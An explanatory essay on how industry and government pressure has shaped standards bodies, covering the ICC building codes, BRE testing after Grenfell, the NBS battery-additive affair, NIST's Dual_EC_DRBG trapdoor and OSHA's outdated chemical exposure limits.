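The International Code Council publishes model building codes that states and cities adopt as law. In 2002 it signed an agreement with the National Association of Home Builders, which represents some 140,000 builders. The agreement guaranteed the association four of the 11 voting seats on the committee that develops the residential code, in return for its support, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes*. The New York Times revealed the agreement in 2019. According to its report, excerpted in the Society of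 Environmental Journalists' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change*, the guarantee covered four of 11 seats on two committees.

Four seats are two short of a majority, so the builders would need allies to win a simple majority vote, but they could block any decision that needed two-thirds on their own. Critics argued that the seats were enough to stop some proposals on energy efficiency and on resistance to floods and hurricanes, according to Pro Builder's *Undisclosed ICC Agreement With NAHB Allegedly Thwarts More Stringent Building Codes* (2019).

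The energy code's record gives the critics' account some support. According to DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights*, the 2009 code was 11% more efficient than the 2006 code, and the 2012 code was 37% more efficient than the 2006 code. DNV, a certification and engineering company, dated the builders' deal to 2011 and reported improvements of only 1% from the 2015 and 2018 codes. But if the deal began in 2002, the builders already had guaranteed seats on at least one committee when the large gains came. The 2009 and 2012 codes may also have used up the easiest savings. These figures therefore don't show how much of the slowdown the seats caused.

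NAHB said the agreement gave builders "a reasonable voice". It also claimed, according to Green Building Advisor's *To Code or Not to Code*, that the 2021 energy code could add up to $31,000 to the cost of a house. That figure came from a local builders' association, so it needs an independent check, but efficiency requirements do raise construction costs, and a committee without builders would probably underestimate them.

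City officials, who could vote on the final text, turned out in support of a more efficient 2021 code. Developers then disputed some of the officials' right to vote. As with the steel companies, one side won by bringing more people. But the city voters were public officials whose governments would have to enforce the code, whereas Allied, which sold a rival product, had paid for its recruits to attend.

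In 2021 the International Code Council (ICC) took the final vote on its energy code away from public officials. Committees that mix officials with industry and other interests now decide the text. The change can be defended as better balance, but it also ended the voting process in which builders had just lost.

### The laboratory's customers

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The first phase of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the flames spread so quickly mainly because the building was clad in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, examined how manufacturers had tested and marketed such products.

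Much of the testing took place at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the British government's building science centre until the government privatised it in 1997. BRE then depended on fees, including those from manufacturers whose products it tested. The inquiry concluded that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests", Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* reported. The inquiry also criticised the British Board of Agrément, which certifies construction products, for "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers", and found that the manufacturers' dishonest strategies succeeded largely because of the board's incompetence.

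In May 2014, for example, the insulation maker Celotex had BRE test a wall that contained its product along with fire-resisting boards at critical points. The wall passed, but BRE's report left out the boards, and Celotex used the result to sell the insulation for tall buildings. The inquiry found that BRE had been complicit. Unlike the ASME letter, the test result was accurate, but it applied to a wall with boards that readers of the report would not have known to include.

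In 2002 the government commissioned BRE to test the type of cladding later used at Grenfell, and it failed catastrophically. Officials received the results that September but did not warn the industry, and official guidance kept a fire standard that appeared to permit the cladding. BRE's former managing director, Debbie Smith, told the inquiry that it was up to the department that commissioned the test to release the results, according to Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt*. A laboratory that lets its clients decide whether to publish can therefore keep a danger secret for a government department as well as for a manufacturer.

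The inquiry traced BRE's poor work on external walls back to 1991, when the government still owned it, so privatisation is only part of the explanation. Supervision of the people running the tests was weak both before and after privatisation.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* read this as a call to replace self-certification and private certification with state certification. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but declined to let it test or certify products, arguing that this would give the regulator its own conflict of interest.

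### What the companies bring

Excluding companies from standards work would keep out many of the people who know how the products fail. In the 1980s ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, according to Justice Lewis Powell's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's Hydrolevel decision. He warned that ASME might protect itself by no longer answering them, leaving consumers to learn about boiler safety from experience or pay for a new government bureaucracy. Even the majority accepted that most of ASME's volunteers served without concern for their employers' interests. The known cases of manipulation are few compared with the 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations that the Department of Justice and FTC counted.

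Self-interest can also bring useful information to light. A justice suggested during the Allied argument that a company may publicise a real danger in a product only because the product competes with its own. The agencies argued in their brief that giving a committee accurate technical information about a rival's safety problems would generally be lawful.

A dispute in 2025 shows the limits of relying on rivals. An NFPA panel had approved thinner copper-clad aluminium wire, and members at the annual meeting voted it down. *High drama at the NFPA. 14 AWG Copper Clad Aluminum Conductors*, a post by brycenesbitt on an electricians' forum, described sellers of competing wire attacking each other's products and tests, each making the case that suited its commercial interest. The Standards Council rejected a claim of vote-rigging but overturned the members' vote. It reasoned that the panel had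 reached consensus at both drafting stages after reviewing several test reports, and that the opponents had submitted no conflicting data.

NFPA's panels draw on manufacturers, the electrical workers' union, contractors, utilities, testing laboratories, and users such as builders and hospitals. In the disputes over plastic tubing and wire, the mixed panel agreed on a product that an open meeting then rejected. At the ICC, critics thought the small committee had been captured, and the wider vote of city officials corrected it. Neither a small committee nor a large meeting is inherently safer. In each case, the weak point was a rule that let one interest increase its own share of the votes.

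### Which safeguards worked

Balance rules address that weakness. IAPMO, which writes plumbing codes, sorts committee members into categories of interest under its *Regulations Governing Committee Projects*, and a standards council uses the categories to choose a balanced membership. A category may not show who a member works for in practice, however. Hardin was an executive at a company that insured and inspected boilers, so he would probably have counted as independent of the manufacturers. But the conglomerate ITT controlled his employer and bought McDonnell & Miller within a year of the meeting at which he and James planned the letter. The home builders' agreement failed in another way, because it set the balance in a private deal before anyone chose the members.

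Antitrust liability led standards bodies to change their practices. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing its written interpretations of its codes. It reviewed them, found a few that needed technical corrections, and printed the corrections alongside the originals. By 2004 NFPA had a conduct guide that told participants to follow its rules "both in letter and in spirit", which would cover behaviour like Allied's. Parties to the 2025 wire dispute cited the Allied case repeatedly. NFPA has also used its antitrust duties to defend its authority. EC&M's *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal* reports that, in an appeal over the meaning of consensus, NFPA's side argued that losing would take away its means of policing its own process.

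However, the remedy is slow. The Supreme Court ruled for Hydrolevel 11 years after the letter, when the company no longer had a business. The remedy is also open mainly to competitors who can prove they lost sales. Tenants in a dangerous building or buyers of poorly insulated houses have no comparable claim against a standards committee. Even Carlon sought no damages for sales it lost where governments had written the code into law, so those losses went uncompensated. Litigation could also discourage qualified people from volunteering for panels. According to the forum account of the wire dispute, someone had apparently sued individual panel members.

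Important facts went undisclosed in every case except Allied's, where the recruits took part openly and the rules let them vote. James's office in ASME was public, but his part in the letter was not. The home builders' agreement stayed private for 17 years, and the government withheld the 2002 cladding results even after the fire. Internal checks did not make up for the lack of disclosure. ASME's investigators cleared the officials involved, and the BRE test reports went out under the laboratory's own procedures. The facts emerged through a Senate hearing, a newspaper and a public inquiry, all outside the standards system. Registers of members' employers and funders, published interpretations and a right for laboratories to release dangerous results would make such discoveries depend less on luck. Similar questions arise over workplace limits on chemical exposure and over company seats on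 the European committee for AI standards.

Governments that adopt a standard could provide another check, but they often enact the text unchanged. Companies that lose inside a standards body already turn to these governments. In September 2025, the Air Conditioning Contractors of America lost its appeals over new electrical safety requirements in the 2026 code. It announced that it would help contractors seek exceptions from states and cities, and named the home builders' association among its likely allies.

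## What has happened when NIST's own work carried legal weight?

NIST has no voting members to recruit and no committee seats to promise, so the tactics that worked at ASME and NFPA would fail there. The most serious pressure on the laboratory, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, has come from inside the government. In 1953 a cabinet member objected to a test result. In the 2000s an intelligence agency steered a standard that NIST's staff lacked the expertise to judge.

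### A paint and a battery additive

The Bureau did very little testing for regulators. In 1952 this work cost about $25,000, or 0.05% of its budget. The main clients for this testing were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which pursued mail fraud. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, the Bureau normally published advice on classes of products without naming brands. It gave results on a named product only to the agency that had requested them.

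The Bureau could easily lose control of its test results, as happened with a waterproofing paint called Aquella. In 1942 the Bureau tested the paint for a private promoter, probably because of wartime need, and rated two painted walls "excellent" and two "good". After further exposure it rated three walls "good" and one "poor". The Bureau had marked the first report confidential, but in 1944 a New York City board published it in full and approved the paint, without mentioning the later results. Magazine articles then praised Aquella, and more than 20,000 people wrote to the Bureau, which sent them a correction by its director. Although nobody had disputed the measurements, the Commerce Secretary withdrew the correction after Georgia's governor took up the cause of people who wanted to distribute the paint.

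The dispute over Battery AD-X2 was much more serious. Drivers in the 1940s often had trouble with car batteries, partly because hard crystals of lead sulphate built up on the plates. Many companies sold powders that supposedly cured this, and the Bureau had been warning against them since 1925. Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, insisted his powder, AD-X2, was different, although it was the usual mixture of sodium and magnesium sulphates. He had many satisfied customers. According to Martin (2025), a historian of science writing in *Physics Today*, the Bureau's scientists suspected that many weak batteries would revive without the powder if customers followed the rest of Ritchie's instructions, which included cleaning the terminals, topping up the fluid and charging slowly.

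In 1952 the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. The staff treated half the batteries, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The Bureau reported no benefit. Ritchie rejected the result because of a late, unwritten change to the rule for diluting the acid.

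That December, staff of the Senate's small business committee announced that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had vindicated AD-X2. The MIT team had drawn no conclusion about AD-X2's commercial value. They had used very dilute acid, found only in a nearly flat battery. The Bureau could reproduce only one of their eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles during slow charging.

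### The firing of Allen Astin

The Post Office issued a fraud order against Ritchie's company in February 1953 and began returning its mail to senders. President Eisenhower's new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had come to Washington promising to help business. He was also a director of a company that had bought a $1,300 replacement battery and then found that AD-X2 seemed to revive the old one. Three days later, the Postmaster General suspended the order at Weeks's request.

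In March, Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the Bureau from distributing information on battery additives. A department official told the Bureau to burn its circular on the subject, but the two sides agreed to lock the copies away instead. On 24 March, Sheaffer asked Astin to resign. A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

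Weeks also had a stronger argument. He said the Bureau was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products, yet its findings could stop a company's advertising and its mail. NIST's official history accepts this as a largely accurate description of the Bureau's power. Senator Homer Ferguson pressed the same point in June, telling Astin that the Bureau could "regulate pretty well through the Post Office fraud order". Astin replied that the Post Office and the FTC did the regulating. He added that all technical progress could count as regulation in Ferguson's sense, since the light bulb had made gas lamps obsolete. The comparison was poor because no agency had used the light bulb as grounds for action against gas-lamp makers, as the Post Office could use the Bureau's findings against a company.

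Within days, the American Physical Society and other organisations protested, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. The associate director for ordnance warned that the weapons divisions, which worked on guided missiles, could become "completely impotent in less than a year". Weeks also needed the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work, and its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organise this unless Astin stayed for the time being. On 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks agreed to let him stay. When Weeks later asked the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of outside scientists that oversees it by law, to suggest successors, it unanimously recommended Astin. Weeks reinstated him in August.

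The Academy's reviewers reported in October that the Bureau's battery testing was excellent and that the evidence supported its view of AD-X2. But by then the Post Office had cancelled its fraud order because it could not prove that Ritchie intended to deceive anyone. The FTC held 103 hearing sessions, and its examiner decided that the testimony of satisfied users offset the laboratory evidence. The Commission dismissed the case in 1956. Martin calls the scientists' victory political and institutional because they never persuaded the government of their findings on the additive.

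The senators mainly objected that the Bureau had not tested AD-X2 in ordinary use. In July 1953, at the reviewers' request, the Bureau treated three cells in its own power supply and left three untreated. After ten and a half years of routine service, the treated cells averaged 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells are a very small sample, and the result came far too late to affect any of the cases.

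Astin kept his post until 1969, but the Bureau's work narrowed. A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended moving its weapons work to the military, and about 2,000 people moved with it. In April, the threat that they would leave had been one of the Bureau's best arguments. Kelly's committee also wanted the Secretary to take responsibility for policy on commercial product tests while the Bureau handled the science. The Bureau eventually stopped doing such tests.

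### Fire-resistant pyjamas

In 1967 Congress tried to divide the work more clearly by amending the Flammable Fabrics Act. The Secretary of Commerce would set the rules, and the Bureau would supply research and test methods. The amendment, *Public Law 90-189* (1967), required the Secretary to follow the normal federal rulemaking procedure and allowed anyone harmed by a standard to challenge it in court. Ritchie had no comparable way to contest a Bureau circular.

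The National Bureau of Standards (1972) told Congress that in 1971 the programme had produced a standard for children's sleepwear up to size 6X and a proposed standard for mattresses. The sleepwear standard followed the amendments by about four years. Kaswell (1972), who supported fire-safe textiles, acknowledged that many respectable textile scientists and engineers thought the sleepwear standard unnecessary.

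Rule-making soon moved out of the Bureau's own department. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which began work in 1973 and took over the Commerce Department's powers under the Act, along with those of the health department and the FTC. The move may have made responsibility clearer, but it delayed new standards. In 1978 Congress's auditors found that the Commission had been slow to develop standards for clothing and upholstered furniture, and they blamed the transfer and the Commission's failure to set priorities, according to LegiStorm's *Improvements Needed in Administering the Flammable Fabrics Act* (1978).

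Meanwhile, many manufacturers treated their pyjama fabric with a chemical called Tris so that it would pass the flame test. Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner and critic of the industry, wrote in *Consumers, Save Your Chickens* that the chemical companies had chosen Tris freely and had not first tested it for toxicity. In 1977 the chemists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames reported in *Flame-retardant additives as possible cancer hazards* that Tris, by then the main flame retardant in children's pyjamas, caused genetic mutations. A two-year study by the National Cancer Institute found that it caused cancer in test animals. In April 1977 the Commission banned Tris from children's clothing, including garments that parents had bought but not yet washed (CPSC, *TRIS-Treated Children's Garments Ban*, 1977).

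The flame test measured what it was designed to measure, but a garment could pass and still pose a hazard that neither the regulator nor the manufacturers had looked for. Court review of the rule gave no protection against such a hazard. The Bureau escaped most of the blame because the Commission was by then responsible for the rule and had to issue the ban. In 1996 the Commission exempted tight-fitting garments and the smallest infant sizes from the requirement. Tight clothing traps less of the air that feeds a fire, according to a CPSC statement. Parents could then buy snug cotton pyjamas without flame retardants.

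### Encryption and the NSA

Encryption created a different problem because the government's best experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects American communications, but it also intercepts and decodes foreign ones, which gave it a reason to want weak codes.

Much of what the public knows about the National Security Agency's influence on NIST comes from *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The committee, which has the same oversight role as the panel that backed Astin, asked seven outside experts for individual reports. The experts included Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Steven Lipner, a security manager at Microsoft.

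The Bureau's first encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, was based on an IBM design called Lucifer. The Bureau consulted the NSA, and the final version had a shorter key and unexplained changes to the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Many cryptographers suspected sabotage. They later discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that compares how a cipher treats pairs of related messages, and found that the NSA's changes to the tables had made the standard stronger against it.

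The shorter key weakened the cipher. Lipner compared the final 56 bits with Lucifer's 128, while Felten compared them with a proposed 64-bit key. Even the cut from 64 bits to 56 left an attacker trying every key with 256 times fewer to try. Lipner noted that a shorter key made the cipher easier to build into the hardware of the time. Felten found no technical justification for going below 64 bits, because a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. NIST has no written record of how the Bureau reached the decision.

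In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress made the Bureau, rather than the NSA, responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computers. The Secretary of Commerce approved the standards, and the President could reject or change them. However, a 1989 memorandum between the two agencies gave a joint working group the right to review NIST's plans before publication. If the agencies disagreed for 60 days, either could refer the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. Felten thought that if the agencies read the memorandum as giving a veto, the veto might have been inconsistent with the law. The corresponding paragraph of a 2010 version kept the advance review but not the requirement that NIST wait for a resolution.

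The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) gave the standards more force by ending agencies' ability to waive them. It also required NIST to consult the NSA, among others. Companies outside government could still choose whether to follow the standards. In the 1990s, users wanted a way to exchange secret keys, but NIST standardised an NSA design that could only produce digital signatures, and most of the private sector adopted a rival method called RSA instead. NIST also published a standard for "escrowed" encryption, in which two government agencies, one of them NIST, held parts of a master key for use in court-approved wiretaps. Industry and some members of Congress opposed it, and it was defunct by the early 2000s.

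### Two constants in a random-number generator

The market was a weaker check on Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random-looking numbers that computers use to make secret keys. The NSA contributed it to a standards committee for the financial industry, and NIST included it in its own guidance in 2006.

The method uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but there is no known practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The guidance specified two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number, s, and uses it in two ways at each step:

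- It calculates sQ, takes one coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 bits and releases the rest as output.
- It calculates sP and uses one coordinate of that point as its next secret number.

Suppose the person who supplied the points had chosen a number, d, and set P equal to dQ. After seeing one block of output, this person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and so recover the point sQ. Because P equals dQ, multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which contains the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which guess was right. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces, including keys. Someone who knows only P and Q cannot do this, because finding d would mean working backwards from them.

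The NSA supplied the points and told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. Members of the financial committee, including NIST, learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005. The committee and NIST added a procedure for users to generate their own points but still recommended the NSA's. Products had to include the NSA's points to be validated under NIST's testing programme, so in practice the guidance bound vendors who wanted to sell to the government. More than 50 validated products contained the algorithm, and some versions of a widely sold software library from the company RSA used it by default.

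In 2006, researchers found that the output was also measurably not random. Dropping more bits would have fixed this and made the trapdoor impractical, since each extra missing bit doubles the number of guesses. NIST left the output unchanged after the NSA argued that no fix was necessary. In 2007, when the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised the trapdoor, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

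In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing standards. The leak caused a public scandal, and within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. In April 2014, NIST removed the algorithm from the draft of its revised guidance, kept the other three methods and told federal buyers to ask vendors to reconfigure their products (NIST, 2014). The final version followed in 2015, as Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) explained in a NIST bulletin. The correction took about ten years from the first warning.

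Felten considered it highly likely that the NSA had built in a trapdoor. Lipner saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt, but found that informal record-keeping had let a potentially weak algorithm through. Nobody has published the number d for the NSA's points, so the case for a deliberate trapdoor rests on the design, the leaked documents and the NSA's resistance to a fix that would have closed it. The experts had only about six weeks for their reports. The NSA sent nobody to meet them and was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release.

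They broadly agreed on NIST's role. NIST had no elliptic curve specialists on staff at the time, and it deferred to an agency that had many. NIST staff admitted that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one. Felten pointed out that NIST could have removed the doubt with little effort by choosing new points in a public ceremony.

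NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended hiring more cryptographers and reviewing the legal duty to consult the NSA. It concluded that NIST should still be able to seek the NSA's advice but must be capable of assessing and rejecting it. NIST staff said they would now credit all of the NSA's contributions in the published standards. None of the experts proposed excluding the NSA, which had found and helped to repair a flaw in an early NIST method for checking that data had not changed.

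### The Cybersecurity Framework

The Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's best-known security document, gained legal weight more gradually. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. NIST held public workshops around the country and published the first version a year later. The framework describes what an organisation should be able to do under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and refers readers to existing standards for details.

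The Framework was voluntary for companies, and Congress tried to keep it that way. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 directed NIST to continue this work with industry and barred federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company based on information it gave NIST for this work. This addressed the problem Ferguson had raised in 1953, because companies could be candid without supplying evidence against themselves.

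In May 2017 President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required federal agency heads to use the Framework and to report on their cyber risks within 90 days. The order applied only to federal agencies, which already had to follow NIST's standards under FISMA. Organisations had by then been using the Framework voluntarily for three years, long enough for its practical problems to emerge. The order caused NIST far less trouble than the Post Office's fraud order had, because it gave no company a reason to attack the underlying work.

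The drawback is that compliance is hard to judge, because each organisation sets its own targets under the Framework. An agency can truthfully report that it uses the document while setting low targets. NERC's early standards had a similar weakness until federal penalties forced it to define violations. NIST had avoided disputes over enforcement partly by writing a document that was hard to enforce.

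### What protected the agency

Scientists were able to save Astin's job because his dismissal was public and easy to understand. The Dual_EC_DRBG case had no comparable event, because the NSA gave its advice through the proper channels and NIST's staff accepted it. Outside cryptographers noticed the danger and published it, but they could not make NIST act, and NIST could dismiss their warnings with a letter. As at ASME and BRE, the decisive disclosure came from outside the standards system.

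Expertise also made a difference. In 1952 the Bureau had three decades of experience with battery additives and could explain why the MIT results looked different. In 2005 NIST had clear legal authority over its encryption guidance, but too few specialists to use it against the NSA. The same shortage could matter for AI models, which the NSA has had a role in testing since 2026.

The law did less to protect the agency's leadership. The 1953 hearings produced no legislation, and Astin returned because Weeks changed his mind under pressure. The director still had no legal protection against dismissal, and when the administration removed the director of CAISI in 2026, it showed that heads of technical bodies can still be dismissed. Custom and the fear of mass resignations protected Astin, and both depend on scientists being willing to act together and on the government needing their work.

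NIST had already used the most useful safeguard against the NSA's quiet influence, an open competition, to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced the Data Encryption Standard. Cryptographers from around the world submitted designs and tried to break one another's. Lipner called this and a later competition examples of best practice. NIST finished the AES competition in 2001, five years before it published Dual_EC_DRBG, but no rule required it to use the same method again.

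## Do binding standards stay correct and up to date?

NIST was slow to withdraw its suspect random-number generator, although it could have changed its guidance at any time. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had far more trouble correcting its workplace standards, because each change needs a formal rule that can survive a lawsuit. Most of its limits on chemicals in workplace air date from 1971, when it copied them from a private list published in 1968.

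### Two years without hearings

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created OSHA and, in section 6(a), gave it two years to turn existing federal standards and "national consensus standards" into binding rules without public comment or hearings. Any later change had to go through section 6(b), under which OSHA publishes a proposal, invites comments and holds a public hearing if anyone asks for one.

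Congress wanted basic protection in place quickly, and employers could not easily oppose making consensus standards binding. Before the Act passed, industry had argued that federal standards were unnecessary because businesses already followed the consensus ones, according to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*. But a Senate report called it essential that the first rules be "constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge grew.

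OSHA published its first package of standards on 29 May 1971, with more than 4,000 for general industry and others for particular trades such as construction. Four decades later, hundreds of OSHA requirements still cited or drew on about 200 consensus standards, and the vast majority of those had never changed.

### Toilet seats and hemlock

Committees had written these standards for voluntary use, and some provisions made little sense as federal law. One, from a standard first adopted in the 1920s, required toilet seats with an open front. Bill Brogan, an early OSHA official, recalled a complaint letter that arrived nailed to half a toilet seat. Under another provision, black streaks in Western hemlock did not count as a defect in wooden ladders.

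In 1978, at President Carter's urging, OSHA cancelled 928 of its roughly 10,000 regulations, Time reported. OSHA (1996) later described them as "nuisance standards", some of which had no direct bearing on safety or health. In 1984 the agency revoked another 153 provisions that used "should" or similar wording instead of "shall" (*Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards*, 1984). OSHA had adopted its standards first and took 13 years to remove this advisory language, whereas NERC later tightened some of its loose standards before they became binding.

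Copying also introduced errors. The private list's limit for "nuisance dust" was meant to cover organic dusts, such as starch, as well as mineral ones, but OSHA printed it in a table headed "Mineral Dusts". In 1986 the commission that hears employers' appeals ruled that the heading had not given employers adequate notice that the limit applied to organic dust.

The trivial rules damaged OSHA's reputation, but few people wanted to keep them. The chemical limits were harder to correct because stricter limits would cost employers money and the evidence was often thin.

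### Where the chemical limits came from

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association despite its name, publishes Threshold Limit Values, the airborne concentrations to which it believes nearly all workers can be exposed every day without harm. The Labor Department had already applied the 1968 list to federal contractors, so the values counted as an existing federal standard. OSHA took about 400 limits from that list and about 25 from the American Standards Association, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014).

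Most of the limits apply to a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift. The employer multiplies each concentration by the hours the worker spent in it, adds the results and divides by eight. In an example from OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993), a worker spends two hours at 150 parts per million (ppm), two hours at 75 and four hours at 50. The average of 81.25 ppm is legal if the limit is 100. For a mixture, the employer divides the concentration of each chemical by its limit, and the fractions must not add up to more than one. If one chemical's limit is too high, the total for any mixture containing it will therefore be too low.

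In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) read ACGIH's 1986 explanation of each limit and judged whether unpublished information from companies had been important in setting it. They concluded that it had been important for 104 of fewer than 600 substances, and that it was the only evidence for 15 of these.

Most of this material was impossible to check. New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for their documents, and nine sent something or commented on their work. ACGIH had cited observations in the rubber industry as evidence that zinc stearate dust was harmless, but the company behind the statement said it had never done an organised study of exposed workers. For an iron compound, ACGIH's summary mentioned that none of the six rats in a DuPont experiment had died. DuPont's report showed that all six had testicular atrophy, though it is unclear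 whether the ACGIH committee received that information.

Arsenic is the clearest case of a weak limit that became law. In 1948 a study found strong evidence of lung and skin cancer among workers at a factory that made arsenic sheep dip. That year ACGIH raised its limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre of air without explanation. When it published its reasons in 1962, it cited a smelting company's experience, as described in a confidential report by the company's medical director. The 500 microgram limit became a federal limit in 1971, and OSHA cut it to 10 in 1978.

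The count of 104 substances is weaker evidence about the limits OSHA adopted, because it comes from the 1986 documentation. For 15 of the limits, company submissions were the only evidence, and most of the submissions with dates were from after 1968. Dow and DuPont employees began drafting for the committee only in 1970. Castleman and Ziem also accepted that other experts would have produced slightly different lists.

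Using company data does not prove capture either, because companies often had the only data. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, complained in 1969 that the chemical industry's contributions on new substances were "pathetic". He wanted more information from companies, though the committee could do little to verify what they sent.

ACGIH now warns against using its values as legal standards without a separate analysis of costs and available controls, an analysis that Section 6(a) did not require.

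### One rule for 428 substances

By the late 1980s OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances under the full procedure. It estimated that reviewing the chemicals then in use at that rate would take decades, so it tried to update hundreds of limits in a single rule. In January 1989 it lowered the limits for 212 substances, set limits for 164 that had none, raised one limit and left 51 unchanged.

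ACGIH's list for 1987–88 determined which substances OSHA considered. For most of them, OSHA did not calculate how many workers would fall ill at each level of exposure. Its staff looked for studies that showed harm below the existing limit, then used their judgement to choose a new one, often with a margin for safety. They discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms about whether they could comply. OSHA expected the new limits to prevent an average of 683 deaths a year.

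Industry and labour broadly supported the update, but some companies and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, challenged it in court. The companies objected to the number of substances covered by one rule and to the short comment period, initially 47 days. The AFL-CIO argued that many limits were too weak and that OSHA had ignored dangerous substances for which ACGIH had no stricter limit.

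In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. The judges accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances at once, but held that each limit needed its own evidence and explanation, according to Justia's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*. That requirement followed from a 1980 case on benzene, a cause of leukaemia, in which the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA must find a significant risk at the existing level before it lowers a limit. The Court gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant, and OSHA has since used that figure as a guide.

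The appeals court found serious gaps in the 1989 rule. OSHA had cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. Its limit for bismuth telluride appeared to depend on one experiment, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. The union's complaint also had substance, because OSHA itself expected 40 extra deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed at the new limit for vinyl bromide. OSHA said it had not set a lower limit because it lacked time and resources.

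The court's remedy was much broader than the dispute, because the challengers had contested only 23 of the 428 limits. Seminario, a union official, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the outcome was extreme. She thought the court should have left the unchallenged limits in place and returned the others to OSHA.

The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and in March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits. It had never had to show that these limits met the test the 1989 rule failed. It announced at the time that many of them were out of date and did not protect workers well enough. Some states that run their own safety programmes kept the 1989 limits, so workers' protection came to depend partly on the state they worked in.

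### What remains of the 1971 limits

OSHA tried again on a smaller scale in 1995. It identified 60 priority substances and cut the list to 20 and then to seven, which staff studied in detail for several years. Almost everyone at a stakeholder meeting agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's method. The agency eventually dropped the project. For some substances, exposure had fallen or companies had already introduced controls. For others, OSHA would have needed substantial resources to finish the analysis.

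In 2014, 95% of OSHA's chemical exposure limits had not changed since 1971, according to Claims Journal (2014). They covered fewer than 500 chemicals, while the Environmental Protection Agency knew of more than 7,600 that companies made or imported in large quantities. Since 1970, OSHA has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances.

The new standards can also lag behind the science. The 1971 limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, was based on a recommendation some 30 years older, according to Safety+Health's *Reaching the limit on PELs*. OSHA lowered the limit in 2006, after petitions, lawsuits and a court order. The new limit was still five times as high as the one that the federal research body in this field, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had recommended in the late 1970s.

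OSHA now describes many of its exposure limits as "outdated and inadequate". Its website lists them beside the limits from California, NIOSH and ACGIH, and recommends that employers consider using those other limits instead. Many large companies already set their own. OSHA thus relies partly on voluntary standards again, including newer editions of the ACGIH list it copied in 1971.

### How long a new rule takes

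The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long OSHA took to issue the 58 significant standards it finished between 1981 and 2010 (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). From the first public sign of work to the final rule, the standards took an average of seven years and nine months. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years, and 16 of the 58 took more than a decade.

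The fastest rule was the 1989 update of the exposure limits, which the court later struck down. The slowest, on construction scaffolds, took OSHA from 1977 to 1996. The average time per rule rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

These figures probably understate how long workers wait. They cover only finished rules, so they exclude the silica dust standard, which OSHA began working on in 1997 and had still not finished in 2012. They also exclude any years when the agency knew of a hazard but had not publicly begun work on it.

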